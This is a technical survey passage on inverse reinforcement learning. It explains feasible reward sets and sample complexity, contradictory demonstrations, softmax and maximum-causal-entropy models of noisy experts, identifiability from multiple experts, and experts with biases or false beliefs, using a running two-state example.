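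For stochastic experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of trajectories must grow with H² in the worst case, where the expert's random choices differ greatly in value. If no single action changes the expected return by more than a fixed amount, the growth is linear again. An optimal expert randomises only between actions of equal value, so this randomness adds little to the number of demonstrations needed for imitation. It matters much more for inferring the reward, because each tie adds an equation that the reward must satisfy.

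Neural networks have also been trained to copy deterministic experts in a simulated walking task. With rewards scaled so that long and short trajectories had the same total reward, the loss did not grow noticeably with the horizon. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences call for a more complicated policy.

### What the expert never shows

IRL requires information about states and actions outside the demonstrations, because an action is optimal only by comparison with the alternatives, whereas an imitator that stays close to the expert's path seldom needs this information. In the running example, an expert who starts in A moves to B at once and remains there, so the modeller never sees what staying in A does. If the modeller knows the transition probabilities from another source, they can still conclude that x ≤ 0.9y. Otherwise, staying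 might also lead to B. The expert could then collect x on the way, so moving would be optimal only if x ≤ 0.

Lazzati and colleagues handle this uncertainty by estimating two sets of rewards. The smaller set contains the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour whatever the unseen transitions are, and the larger one contains those that explain it for at least one possible version of those transitions. With y = 1 and no reward for moving, the smaller set requires x ≤ 0 and the larger one x ≤ 0.9, so the true reward, x = 0.5, is only in the larger set.

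They call the general form of this result a bitter lesson. If all the data come from a deterministic expert, every reward function in the smaller set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. No such function can describe an expert who, like the one in A, gives up something now to gain more later. IRL then comes close to behavioural cloning. Determinism is a disadvantage here because an expert who always takes the same action in a state never shows what the other actions would do.

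The remedy is a second set of trajectories from someone who tries other actions, whether or not that person is good at the task. Knowing the effect of even one alternative action, if it differs from the effect of the expert's, allows the smaller set of rewards to include some that are higher for the alternative. Greater accuracy requires a larger second set of trajectories. A cautious version of the algorithm also allows for sampling error and sorts proposed rewards into feasible, infeasible and undecided. It was tested on highway driving data, with rewards that a person could interpret.

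Even when all the transitions are known, demonstrations don't show what the expert would do in states it avoids. Suppose A had a third, unrewarded action leading to a state C. An expert who goes to B instead shows that C is worth at most 10y, but not how much less it is worth or what the expert would do there. Under the stricter definition of optimality, the feasible set depends on the expert's action in C, which demonstrations starting in A will never show, however many there are.

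### How many samples the feasible set needs

Estimating the whole feasible reward set takes many samples even if the learner already knows the expert's policy, because it has to learn the transition probabilities. Metelli and colleagues analysed this case in 2023 for a learner that can try any action in any state as often as it likes. They proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples is at least of order

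(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in a trajectory, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and ε is the permitted error. Every reward in the true set must be within ε of some reward in the estimated set at every state, action and step, and vice versa. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples and doubling H multiplies it by eight, while a smaller δ adds few samples. The S inside the brackets appears because the learner must estimate a probability for each possible next state. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

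Trying every action equally often achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. With 20 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and unchanging transition probabilities, the lower bound is about 14,000 samples and the upper bound about 2.3 billion. The constants differ so much that the formula is useful for seeing how the requirement grows, but not for planning a particular study.

A small error in the transition probabilities normally causes only a small error in the feasible set. Metelli and colleagues show that this can fail when the modeller restricts the reward, for instance by making it depend only on the state. Suppose moving takes the expert from A to B 55 per cent of the time, staying does so 50 per cent, and the expert otherwise remains in A. If the expert chooses to move, the reward y in B must be at least the reward x in A. But a learner whose estimates put the two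 percentages in the wrong order will conclude that y ≤ x. The learner must try each action about 540 times to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the order right.

Komanduru and Honorio express this difficulty as a number, β. It is a margin by which all the optimality inequalities can hold at once, for some reward whose absolute values add up to 1. If moving always leads to B and staying never does, β can be as large as 1, leaving out state B because it offers no choice. With 55 and 50 per cent, it can be at most 0.084. A positive β is their separability condition, and under it they need a number of samples of order

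(n² / β²) × log(nk)

for n states and k actions, provided that no state is too hard to reach. The smaller β in the example therefore raises the requirement about 140 times. If β is zero, the expert's policy can be optimal only in a tie, and no finite sample is enough, because the slightest estimation error turns the tie into a preference. Their guarantee is that the expert's policy is optimal for the inferred reward under the true transition probabilities. It doesn't say that the inferred reward is the expert's.

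### Too many states to visit

These requirements grow with the number of states, which in driving or flying is practically unlimited. To handle large state spaces, planning methods often assume a linear MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved that a learner estimating the feasible set under this assumption may still have to observe the expert in every state, even if the expert is deterministic.

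*Reward Compatibility* gives a short proof that observing the expert in all but one state may not be enough to identify which rewards are consistent with its behaviour. The proof uses a one-step problem with two actions and any number of states. The first action earns the same unknown reward w in every state, and the second earns zero. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, w can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, w must be 0. A learner that has seen the expert take the first action in every state but one can't tell which case applies.

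The feasible set is so sensitive because all infeasible rewards count as equally wrong. *Reward Compatibility* replaces this test with a score, the expected return that the expert forgoes under the proposed reward. Its example is an expert who eats a muffin when a cake is also available. One reward gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, and another gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so the feasible set excludes both, but the expert forgoes only 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second. In the one-step problem, a single exception among 1,000 equally likely states lowers the expert's expected return by at most 0.001, so the learner can miss it with little effect on the score.

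Computing the score requires estimating the expert's return under a proposed reward and the best achievable return. The expert's return is estimated by averaging over the demonstrations. If a trajectory's total reward is between 0 and R, 185 trajectories are enough to estimate this average to within a tenth of R with 95 per cent probability, whatever the number of states. The best achievable return is harder to estimate because the learner has to explore the environment. In linear MDPs, the algorithm in *Reward Compatibility* needs on the order of (H⁵d/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) exploratory trajectories, regardless of the number of states, where ε is now the error in the score. Without the linear structure, the requirement has the same form as for the feasible set, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

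The modeller has to supply the rewards to be scored, put them on a common scale and choose a threshold for accepting them.

### When the demonstrations disagree

Suppose the recordings contain ten visits to A, and the expert moves in nine of them and stays in one. Strict optimality then requires x = 0.9y, as it does for any expert who takes both actions. One slip is enough to impose this equation, even if the expert moves nine thousand times. The true reward, x = 0.5 and y = 1, does not satisfy it and is no longer feasible. If the reward depends only on the state, the equation becomes x = y and only constant rewards remain feasible.

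In a construction by Metelli and colleagues, where rewards range from −1 to 1, adding a second action to the expert's policy moves the feasible set by a distance of at least 1, however rarely the expert takes that action.

Collecting more demonstrations makes the problem worse. If the expert slips on 1 per cent of visits, the chance of at least one slip is about 10 per cent in 10 visits, 63 per cent in 100 and 95 per cent in 300. A modeller with more data is therefore more likely to conclude that the expert is indifferent. An algorithm can also hide the contradiction, as the one in *Offline Inverse RL* does, by assuming that the expert has one action per state and taking that action from any one visit. With these ten visits, it could infer either x ≤ 0.9y or x ≥ 0.9y, depending on which visit it used.

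Scoring rewards is more forgiving. Suppose the expert stayed for one step and then moved, so that the ten visits come from nine demonstrations. Under the true reward, the expert lost 0.4 by staying, or about 0.04 per demonstration. A modeller who tolerates a loss of 0.05 per demonstration would keep the true reward and, with y = 1, accept any x from 0.45 to about 0.905. The chosen tolerance alone sets the lower limit. The best score still goes to x = 0.9, because under that reward the expert lost nothing. A tolerance can therefore keep the true reward from being rejected but gives no reason to prefer it, whereas a model that assigns probabilities to slips can also use the fact that the expert moved on nine visits and stayed on one.

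### Finding the cause of a contradiction

The odd stay may be a slip, but the expert could instead be indifferent, facing a deadline that the modeller has overlooked, or responding to something that the recordings leave out. These explanations predict different patterns in the existing data and different behaviour if the road to B takes two steps instead of one.

| Explanation | When the expert stays | On the two-step road |
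|---|---|---|
| Indifference (x = 0.9y) | At any time, in any proportion | Always stays |
| Deadline | Only near the end | Starts staying earlier |
| Unrecorded circumstance | Whenever the circumstance is present | Depends on the circumstance |
| Slip (x = 0.5, y = 1) | At odd moments, usually moving next | Still moves, apart from slips |

A deadline is the easiest explanation to check, because the modeller can sort the visits by the number of decisions left. The earlier expert with a deadline, who didn't discount rewards, never stays and then moves, so observing a stay followed by a move rules out this explanation. On the two-step road, the expert is indifferent with four decisions left instead of two.

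A match with the deadline may still be a coincidence. If one of the ten visits came at the last decision, a random slip would fall on that visit one time in ten. The evidence would be much stronger if three of thirty visits came at the last decision and the expert stayed on exactly those three, since three random slips would fall on those visits only once in 4,060 times. If the deadline is real, the demonstrations need to include at least one visit to each combination of state and stage.

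Unrecorded circumstances are harder to identify because there are so many candidates. For example, the road to B might be closed when it rains. If it rained only on the day the expert stayed, adding the weather to the state removes the contradiction. But if the modeller looks through 20 irrelevant circumstances, each present on a tenth of visits, there is about a 55 per cent chance that at least one was present only on the day the expert stayed. The modeller should therefore check the new state variable on demonstrations that were not used to choose it. Adding variables until every visit has its own state would remove any contradiction, but the model would then fit whatever the expert did.

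On the original road, an indifferent expert and an expert who slips look much alike, because either can stay at any time. Lengthening the road by one step helps distinguish them. For the indifferent expert, staying becomes strictly better, with a value of 9y against 8.1y for moving. An expert with x = 0.5 and y = 1 still does better by moving, with a value of 8.1 against 5 for staying. Two demonstrations on the two-step road would usually settle the question, because an expert who slips one time in ten would choose to stay at the first decision in both only one time in a hundred.

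The modeller needs to know what caused the odd visit before deciding what to do with it. Deleting it is reasonable if it was a slip or a recording error. If the expert is indifferent, the visit is the most informative one in the data, because it fixes the ratio of x to y. If a deadline or an unrecorded circumstance caused it, the visit shows what the expert does in a different state, and deleting it would remove the only evidence about that state.

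## Modelling the expert as noisy: stochastic alternatives

An expert who moves on nine visits to state A and stays on one may still be following an optimal deterministic policy, if an unrecorded factor changes between visits. The modeller can give this factor a probability distribution instead of trying to identify it. Rust used this approach in his 1987 model of engine replacement, and it became standard in dynamic discrete choice.

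### An optimal expert with private information

Suppose that at every step each action a carries an extra reward ε(a) on top of r(s, a). Economists call these extra rewards shocks. The expert sees them before choosing, but the observer never does. They average zero, so they favour staying on some days and moving on others. The bus company's superintendent, for example, might find replacing an engine more attractive on a day when the workshop is empty.

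The full state is now the pair (s, ε), and the expert solves an ordinary planning problem over these pairs, taking the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the shocks are new at every step and don't affect the transitions, Q doesn't depend on the current shocks. The policy is a deterministic function of the pair, since ties have probability zero.

To calculate how often the observer will see each action, the modeller has to choose a distribution for the shocks. Rust used independent Gumbel shocks, which have a longer tail on the right than on the left. With mean zero and scale λ, a Gumbel shock is at most e with probability

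exp(−exp(−e/λ − c)),

where c is about 0.577. Let M be the largest of the totals Q(s, a) + ε(a). M is at most m only if every total is, so the modeller multiplies the probabilities for all the actions, which adds up their inner exponentials:

P(M ≤ m) = exp(−exp(−m/λ − c) × Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)).

M therefore has a Gumbel distribution too, with the same scale and with mean

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

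This is the value of being in s before the expert sees the shocks. Combining it with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) gives the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smoothed maximum. The smoothed maximum is at least as large as the largest Q, and exceeds it by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions.

The choice probabilities follow from the same multiplication. For action a to win with a total of m, its own total must be m and every other total must be lower. The density of that event is the density of M at m, multiplied by a fraction that doesn't depend on m. This fraction is the probability of choosing a:

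π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ).

Machine learning researchers call this rule softmax, and economists call it multinomial logit.

In the running example, B offers no choice, so it is still worth 10 and moving is still worth 9. With λ = 0.2, solving the soft Bellman equation gives V(A) = 9.03, so staying is worth 8.63 and the expert moves with probability 0.867. Given the shocks, the expert's choice is deterministic. The expert stays whenever the shock for staying exceeds the shock for moving by more than 0.37. It does slightly better than an expert without shocks, who gets 9, because it can stay when the shocks make staying better.

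Rawat and Rust describe both the Gumbel distribution and the independence of the shocks over time as restrictive assumptions that make computation easier. With normally distributed shocks, for example, there is no such formula, so the modeller has to approximate the probabilities numerically. Independence fails when a workshop stays empty for a week, because an expert who notices this today will plan around it tomorrow.

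### A reward for randomness

Machine learning researchers reached the same equations from a different starting point. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues objected that maximum-margin planning does badly when no policy is clearly better than all the others, which is common in noisy data. Feature matching is ambiguous because many policies can match the expert's features. They therefore chose the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories among those that match the features. Entropy measures randomness and is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so this choice adds as little structure as possible beyond what the data require. They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxi drivers and used it to recommend routes that avoid traffic as the drivers do.

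The entropy of whole trajectories causes trouble when transitions are random. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it includes the randomness of the environment as well as the policy's, and so favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose one action has a certain outcome and another leads to either of two equally good outcomes by a coin toss. The actions are worth the same, but maximising trajectory entropy would make the expert gamble two times out of three. In 2010, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced a measure that avoids this. In an MDP, causal entropy counts only the randomness of each action given the current state. Under the resulting model, the expert maximises

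E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ], where H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a).

To see why this leads to softmax, consider one state with given action values. The expert chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a) + λH(π). Let π* be the softmax policy and V the smoothed maximum, so that Q(s, a) = V(s) + λ log π*(a | s). Substituting this for Q turns the objective into

V(s) − λ Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / π*(a | s) ).

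The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The best policy is therefore softmax, and its value is V(s), as with Gumbel shocks.

In the original formulation, the modeller maximises causal entropy subject to matching the expert's feature expectations, and the reward weights emerge as the multipliers on these constraints. In practice, the modeller starts with some weights, solves the soft Bellman equation and computes the resulting feature expectations. The modeller then raises the weight of any feature that the expert accumulates more of than the model does, lowers the others and repeats. The weights that match the features also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, as long as the likelihood discounts later choices in the same way as the features.

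### What the randomness means

The economic and machine learning models use the same equations but interpret them differently, as Rawat and Rust explained in August 2026. For economists, the entropy term is the average of the private shocks that the expert collects. When the expert takes action a, the shock it collects averages −λ log π(a | s), which in the running example is 0.40 when it stays and 0.03 when it moves. The overall average is 0.08, which equals λ times the entropy of the policy. In IRL, the entropy term instead represents a direct preference for mixed policies, and Rawat and Rust don't see why people should have one.

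They discuss a possible justification. Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that softmax choices can come from an expert who incurs a penalty for acquiring information about the options, with the penalty measured by entropy. But that result covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence would mean adding the expert's changing beliefs to the state. Gleave and Toyer offer another interpretation, in which the bonus is a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes.

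Choices alone can't settle which interpretation is right. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* explains that private shocks and an entropy bonus yield the same structural model. The interpretation still matters to anyone deciding whether to change the environment. Suppose a planner could remove the option of staying in A. If the expert stays 13 per cent of the time for good private reasons, removing the option lowers the expert's value from 9.03 to 9. If those stays are mistakes, removing it raises the expert's value from 8.94 to 9.

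### Softmax on the ordinary action values

The Boltzmann-rational model also treats departures from the best action as mistakes, but it uses different action values. The expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* comes from the ordinary Bellman equation. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the approach to IRL. The model is internally inconsistent because the expert may make a mistake now but values each action as though it will make none later.

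In the running example with β = 5, the action gap is 0.4, so the probability of moving is 1/(1 + exp(−5 × 0.4)) = 0.881. The maximum causal entropy model with λ = 0.2 gives 0.867. Staying is slightly more attractive under this model because the expert gets another choice in A but has none in B.

| β | λ | P(move), Boltzmann-rational | P(move), maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.599 | 0.390 |
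| 2 | 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.982 |

Both models approach the deterministic policy as the noise vanishes, but with a lot of noise they differ in which action is more common. At λ = 1, the entropy model's expert usually stays, because the entropy it gains from future choices outweighs the reward it gives up. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes the best action most often at every noise level.

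The limit is deterministic only if there is no tie. At x = 0.9 and y = 1, the Boltzmann-rational expert moves half the time whatever β is. In the entropy model, the expert moves 16.5 per cent of the time whatever λ is, so even an arbitrarily small reward for randomness leads to that particular mixture.

Reversibility affects both models through the action values. At x = 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 5 stays by mistake about one time in eight. At x = 1.3, moving can't be undone, so the action gap is ten times as large and the expert moves by mistake about once in 500 million visits.

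The models also treat branching routes differently. Suppose an expert who doesn't discount can go left, where a single route leads to a prize, or right, where two equally good routes lead to the same prize. A Boltzmann-rational expert goes left half the time and takes each right-hand route a quarter of the time, whereas the entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Rawat and Rust call the first pattern label bias and count its absence as an advantage of the entropy model. Equal probabilities make sense if the routes are distinct, but the Boltzmann-rational prediction is more plausible if the two on the right are lanes of the same road.

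### Estimating the reward from nine moves and one stay

Under strict optimality, nine moves and one stay imply x = 0.9y. Under either noisy model, they are what we would expect from an expert who moves about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the modeller knows that y = 1 and that moving has no reward. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 5 moves 90 per cent of the time if its action gap is log(9)/5 ≈ 0.44. The gap is 0.9 − x, so x is about 0.46, compared with its true value of 0.5.

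The entropy model needs one more step because staying leads to another noisy choice. The value of A is 9 − 0.2 log(0.9) = 9.02, and staying must be worth 0.44 less than moving, or 8.56. Subtracting 0.9 × 9.02 gives x as about 0.44. This is lower than the Boltzmann estimate because, in this model, part of the value of staying comes from the later noisy choice.

Hotz and Miller introduced this kind of calculation to dynamic discrete choice in 1993. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm tries different reward parameters and solves the soft Bellman equation again for each. Hotz and Miller avoid most of that computation by reading the differences between action values directly from the choice frequencies. As Rawat and Rust explain, errors in the estimated frequencies then carry over into the estimated reward. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced these errors by using the fitted reward to update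 the choice probabilities and repeating the estimation. If the process converges, it gives the same estimate as Rust's method applied to the choices alone.

Ten visits leave a lot of uncertainty whichever method the modeller uses. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of moving runs from about 0.60 to 0.98. With β = 5, this corresponds to values of x from 0.82 down to 0.10. With 900 moves in 1,000 visits, the range for x narrows to 0.42–0.50.

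Bayesian IRL represents this uncertainty with a probability distribution over rewards. The modeller multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of the demonstrations under the Boltzmann-rational model. If the prior for x is uniform from 0 to 1, then after the ten visits x has a mean of 0.41 and a 90 per cent chance of being between 0.08 and 0.72. Rawat and Rust credit Ramachandran and Amir with showing that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin rule returns the most probable reward under a particular prior that favours rewards close to zero in most states.

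Ramachandran and Amir's sampling method has to solve the forward problem many times, which limits it to small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by first estimating a distribution over Q*, then subtracting the discounted value of the next state to get the reward. This subtraction requires no planning, unlike computing Q* from the reward. On 100 random 8 × 8 grids, the method's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states, though it had the advantage of knowing the β that generated the demonstrations. The method also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels.

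### What the choice frequencies identify

Unlike a deterministic policy, softmax probabilities reveal the size of the action gaps, because in any state

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = λ log( π(a | s) / π(a′ | s) ).

Cao and colleagues work out the consequences for the reward. Their Theorem 1 takes any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any choice of a value V(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then makes that policy optimal in the entropy model and gives the states those values:

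r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + λ log π(a | s).

This is the formula for the feasible reward set under optimality, except that the observed frequency fixes the loss ζ(s, a) at −λ log π(a | s), so only the state values remain free.

With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent probabilities, since they sum to 1 in each state, which leaves n unknowns. For 20 states and 4 actions, the policy removes 60 of the 80 unknowns. The running example has three rewards (for staying, for moving and in B) and one observed probability, so two unknowns remain. If moving is known to have no reward and the expert moves 86.7 per cent of the time, the possible rewards lie on the line x = 0.9y − 0.4, whereas the optimality model allows the whole region x ≤ 0.9y.

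Economists usually remove the remaining freedom by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. In A, that action could be moving. B has only one action, so the assumption means knowing y. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can fit the observed policy perfectly and still give wrong predictions in a new environment.

Some questions can be answered without the missing numbers. Setting every V(s) to zero gives the reward λ log π(a | s), which in the example is −0.40 for staying, −0.03 for moving and 0 in B. Always moving is then worth −0.03 and always staying −4.03. The difference of 4 is the same as under the true reward, where the two policies are worth 9 and 5. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that this reward works for comparing any two policies in the original environment. The comparison doesn't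 work if the environment changes. On a seven-step road, a learner using this reward would still leave A, even though going to B would be worth less than staying under the true reward.

A second expert can supply the missing information if it has the same reward but a different discount factor or environment. Suppose another expert in A has γ = 0.8, also has λ = 0.2, and moves 78.7 per cent of the time. Its behaviour gives the line x = 0.8y − 0.3, which crosses the first expert's line at x = 0.5 and y = 1, the true values. The calculation sets the reward for moving to zero. Adding the same constant to all three rewards would not change either expert's behaviour, so behaviour cannot determine that constant.

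In general, applying Theorem 1 to both experts and subtracting one formula from the other removes the reward and leaves nk linear equations in the experts' 2n state values. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is unique up to a constant if these equations determine the values sufficiently well. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test of whether the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1, one less than the number of unknowns. If the experts differ only in their discount factors, it is enough to check that the differences between the actions' transition matrices have a combined rank of n − 1. In the running example, P_move − P_stay has one non-zero row, so its rank is 1, as required.

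A problem can pass the test and still give unreliable estimates. If the second expert's discount factor were 0.89, the two lines would be almost parallel, and an error of 0.01 in the height of one would change the estimate of y by 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the same error changes it by 0.1. Cao and colleagues note that, for this reason, the equations need to be well conditioned.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the expert's actions. Such exogenous variables include the weather and, for a small investor, market prices. An expert who receives an extra reward of 1 whenever it rains behaves exactly like one who doesn't, because neither can affect the rain. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the variable stays beyond the expert's control.

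### How much comes from the assumed noise

Everything these models infer beyond x ≤ 0.9y depends on assumptions about how the expert errs or what private shocks it receives. Cao and colleagues assume that λ is known. In the Boltzmann-rational model, if the expert moves nine times out of ten, the data determine only that β times the action gap is 2.2. With y = 1, the data fit equally well with x = 0.02 and β = 2.5, x = 0.46 and β = 5, or x = 0.68 and β = 10. As β grows, x approaches 0.9, the value that strict optimality requires. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* therefore sets λ to 1 by convention and measures rewards in units of noise.

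Knowing the amount of noise isn't enough either, because its form also matters. Suppose the expert chooses the wrong action by accident on a tenth of visits, regardless of the stakes. We can then infer from nine moves in ten visits only that moving is better, so x could be anything below 0.9. If the ten visits come from ten different people, each person may be deterministic, with x below 0.9 for nine of them and above 0.9 for the other.

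The list of actions also affects the answer. Suppose the modeller records "stay sitting" and "stay standing" as two actions with the same reward and the same effect. Softmax gives each its own share of the probability, so for a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 5 to move nine times out of ten, x must now be 0.32 instead of 0.46. Under the optimality model, the duplicate would only add a tie between the two ways of staying.

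The dependence is clearest when the expert is truly deterministic. If the expert moves on all ten visits, the likelihood under a softmax model keeps rising as x falls, so the best estimate is the lowest value the modeller allows. With a lower limit of zero, the estimate is x = 0, as in Ng and Russell's programme. A prior only slows the estimate's fall towards zero. With a uniform prior on x from 0 to 1 and β = 5, the posterior mean is 0.24 after ten moves and about 0.02 after a thousand. The modeller becomes more certain of a wrong value because, under the model, the absence of mistakes is evidence of a large gap.

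The frequencies are still useful despite this objection. If an expert moves 90 per cent of the time in one state and 60 per cent in another, the gap in value between moving and the alternative is larger in the first state under any rule that makes bigger mistakes rarer, as long as the same rule applies in every state. The modeller can therefore rank the gaps with a weaker assumption than softmax, but needs to know the exact rule to measure them.

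### Choosing β

An experimenter can't infer β from behaviour in a single environment, but can estimate it by changing the reward by a known amount. Suppose the experimenter adds 0.2 to the expert's reward each time it stays. With x = 0.5, y = 1 and β = 5, the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the probability of moving falls from 0.881 to 0.731. The log-odds of moving fall by 1, and dividing this by the added 0.2 gives β = 5. This calculation doesn't require knowing x or y, as long as moving remains the better action. If the added reward is in money, the inferred rewards are in money too. The method needs a fair amount of data, because even 365 visits with the added reward and 365 without it give a standard error of about 1 on β.

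Without such an experiment, the modeller has to guess β. Bajgar and colleagues used gridworlds to test the effect of a wrong guess, with four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal. They fitted each type of expert's demonstrations under all four values, repeating this 30 times with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. They measured the difference between the expert's probability of taking the best action and the learner's prediction of that probability. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a noisier expert than the real one. Overall, slightly underestimating β seemed to do less harm than overestimating it. A low β makes each observed action weaker evidence, which keeps the learner closer to its prior when it has little data.

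That result is a reason to guess β low when predicting behaviour in the same environment, but it doesn't carry over to inferring the reward. In the running example, suppose the true β is 5 and the modeller has unlimited data. Assuming β = 2.5 gives x = 0.1, and assuming β = 10 gives x = 0.7, so here halving β causes twice the error that doubling it does. Both guesses reproduce the probability of 0.881 exactly, but the longest road to B worth taking is 21 steps under the low guess and 3 under the high one, when the true limit is 6.

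## Modelling the expert as limited, biased, learning or teaching

Noisy models treat departures from the best action as random, but some errors are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline without wanting to. People tend to underestimate how long their work will take, and an observer who knows this can correct for it. An observer who allows only for random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

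An expert who makes the same mistake on every visit to a state still follows a deterministic policy, so more demonstrations won't reveal the mistake.

### Experts who never leave A

Suppose the expert in the running example plans only one step ahead. Staying in A gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and moving gives none, so the expert stays, and it makes the same comparison at every later step.

A present-biased expert can make the same choice for a different reason. Suppose it halves all future reward, on top of the usual discounting, and is naive, so it doesn't expect to have this bias at the next step. Moving now looks worth half of 9, or 4.5. Staying now and moving at the next step looks worth 0.5 plus half of 8.1, or 4.55. The expert therefore stays, intending to move next time. But the comparison is the same next time, so it never moves and collects 5 instead of 9.

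An observer who assumes the expert is optimal concludes in both cases that x is at least 0.9y, when it is really 0.5y, and so would see no harm in closing the road to B.

False beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose the expert plans perfectly but believes that an attempt to move succeeds only one time in ten and otherwise leaves it in A. The expert then values one attempt at 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.95, slightly less than the 5 from staying, so it never tries the road and therefore never discovers its mistake.

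The table gives the values each expert would calculate at x = 0.5 and y = 1, and the condition under which it stays.

| Expert | Staying | Moving | Stays if x is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 8.6 | 9 | 0.9y |
| Plans one step ahead | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Plans two steps ahead | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.47y |
| Naive, halves future reward | 4.55 | 4.5 | 0.45y |
| Believes that moving rarely works | 5 | 4.95 | 0.47y |

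An observer who knows which kind of expert this is can draw a correct conclusion from the last column. The two-step planner and the expert with the false belief have the same threshold, 0.9y/1.9, so they behave identically for all positive x and y. An observer could distinguish them by telling them that the road is open, because only the expert with the false belief would then leave.

Present bias can leave an expert without a consistent deterministic policy. A sophisticated expert has the same bias as the naive one but knows that the bias will persist. If it expects to move at the next step, it values staying now at 4.55 and moving now at 4.5, so it stays. If it expects to stay forever, staying now is worth only 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.75, so it moves. It therefore cannot consistently plan either to move at every step or to stay at every step. The only consistent policy that treats every step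 alike is to move with probability 7/9, so an observer may see this expert act differently on different visits although it makes no random errors.

### Inferring biases and beliefs along with preferences

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models such experts as computer programs and uses Bayesian inference to infer their preferences from their actions. The experts use hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). If k = 1 and a step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to the expert, so it prefers $100 now. But it prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. On day 30, it switches to the $100.

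An expert in this model has preferences, beliefs about the world, a discount rate k, softmax noise and a type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated). The method starts from uniform priors and computes how probable each combination of these is given the observed actions.

The test environment was a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One expert walks towards the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. This is inefficient whichever food the expert prefers, since the other branch is closer to the start. It makes sense if the expert is naive. In that case, the expert must value the café more than the doughnuts, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that they could resist the doughnuts on the way.

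Another expert reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the tempting branch. It may be sophisticated, or it may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

In a third test, the expert chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts, but the full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the expert preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54 per cent (±7 percentage points) chose the café. The margin of error includes an even split, so the agreement between people and model is weak evidence. Another experiment gives better evidence that people reason about temptation. Its 120 subjects knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had gone to the café before. They rated highest the explanations that the first walker gave in to temptation and the second avoided it.

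Human judgement is a convenient standard because nobody can observe a person's true reward directly, but people and the model could share mistaken assumptions. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative standard as a priority for further work.

### What a known bias can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased expert can reveal more about its reward than an optimal one to an observer who knows the bias, because the biased expert's behaviour can vary more with the reward.

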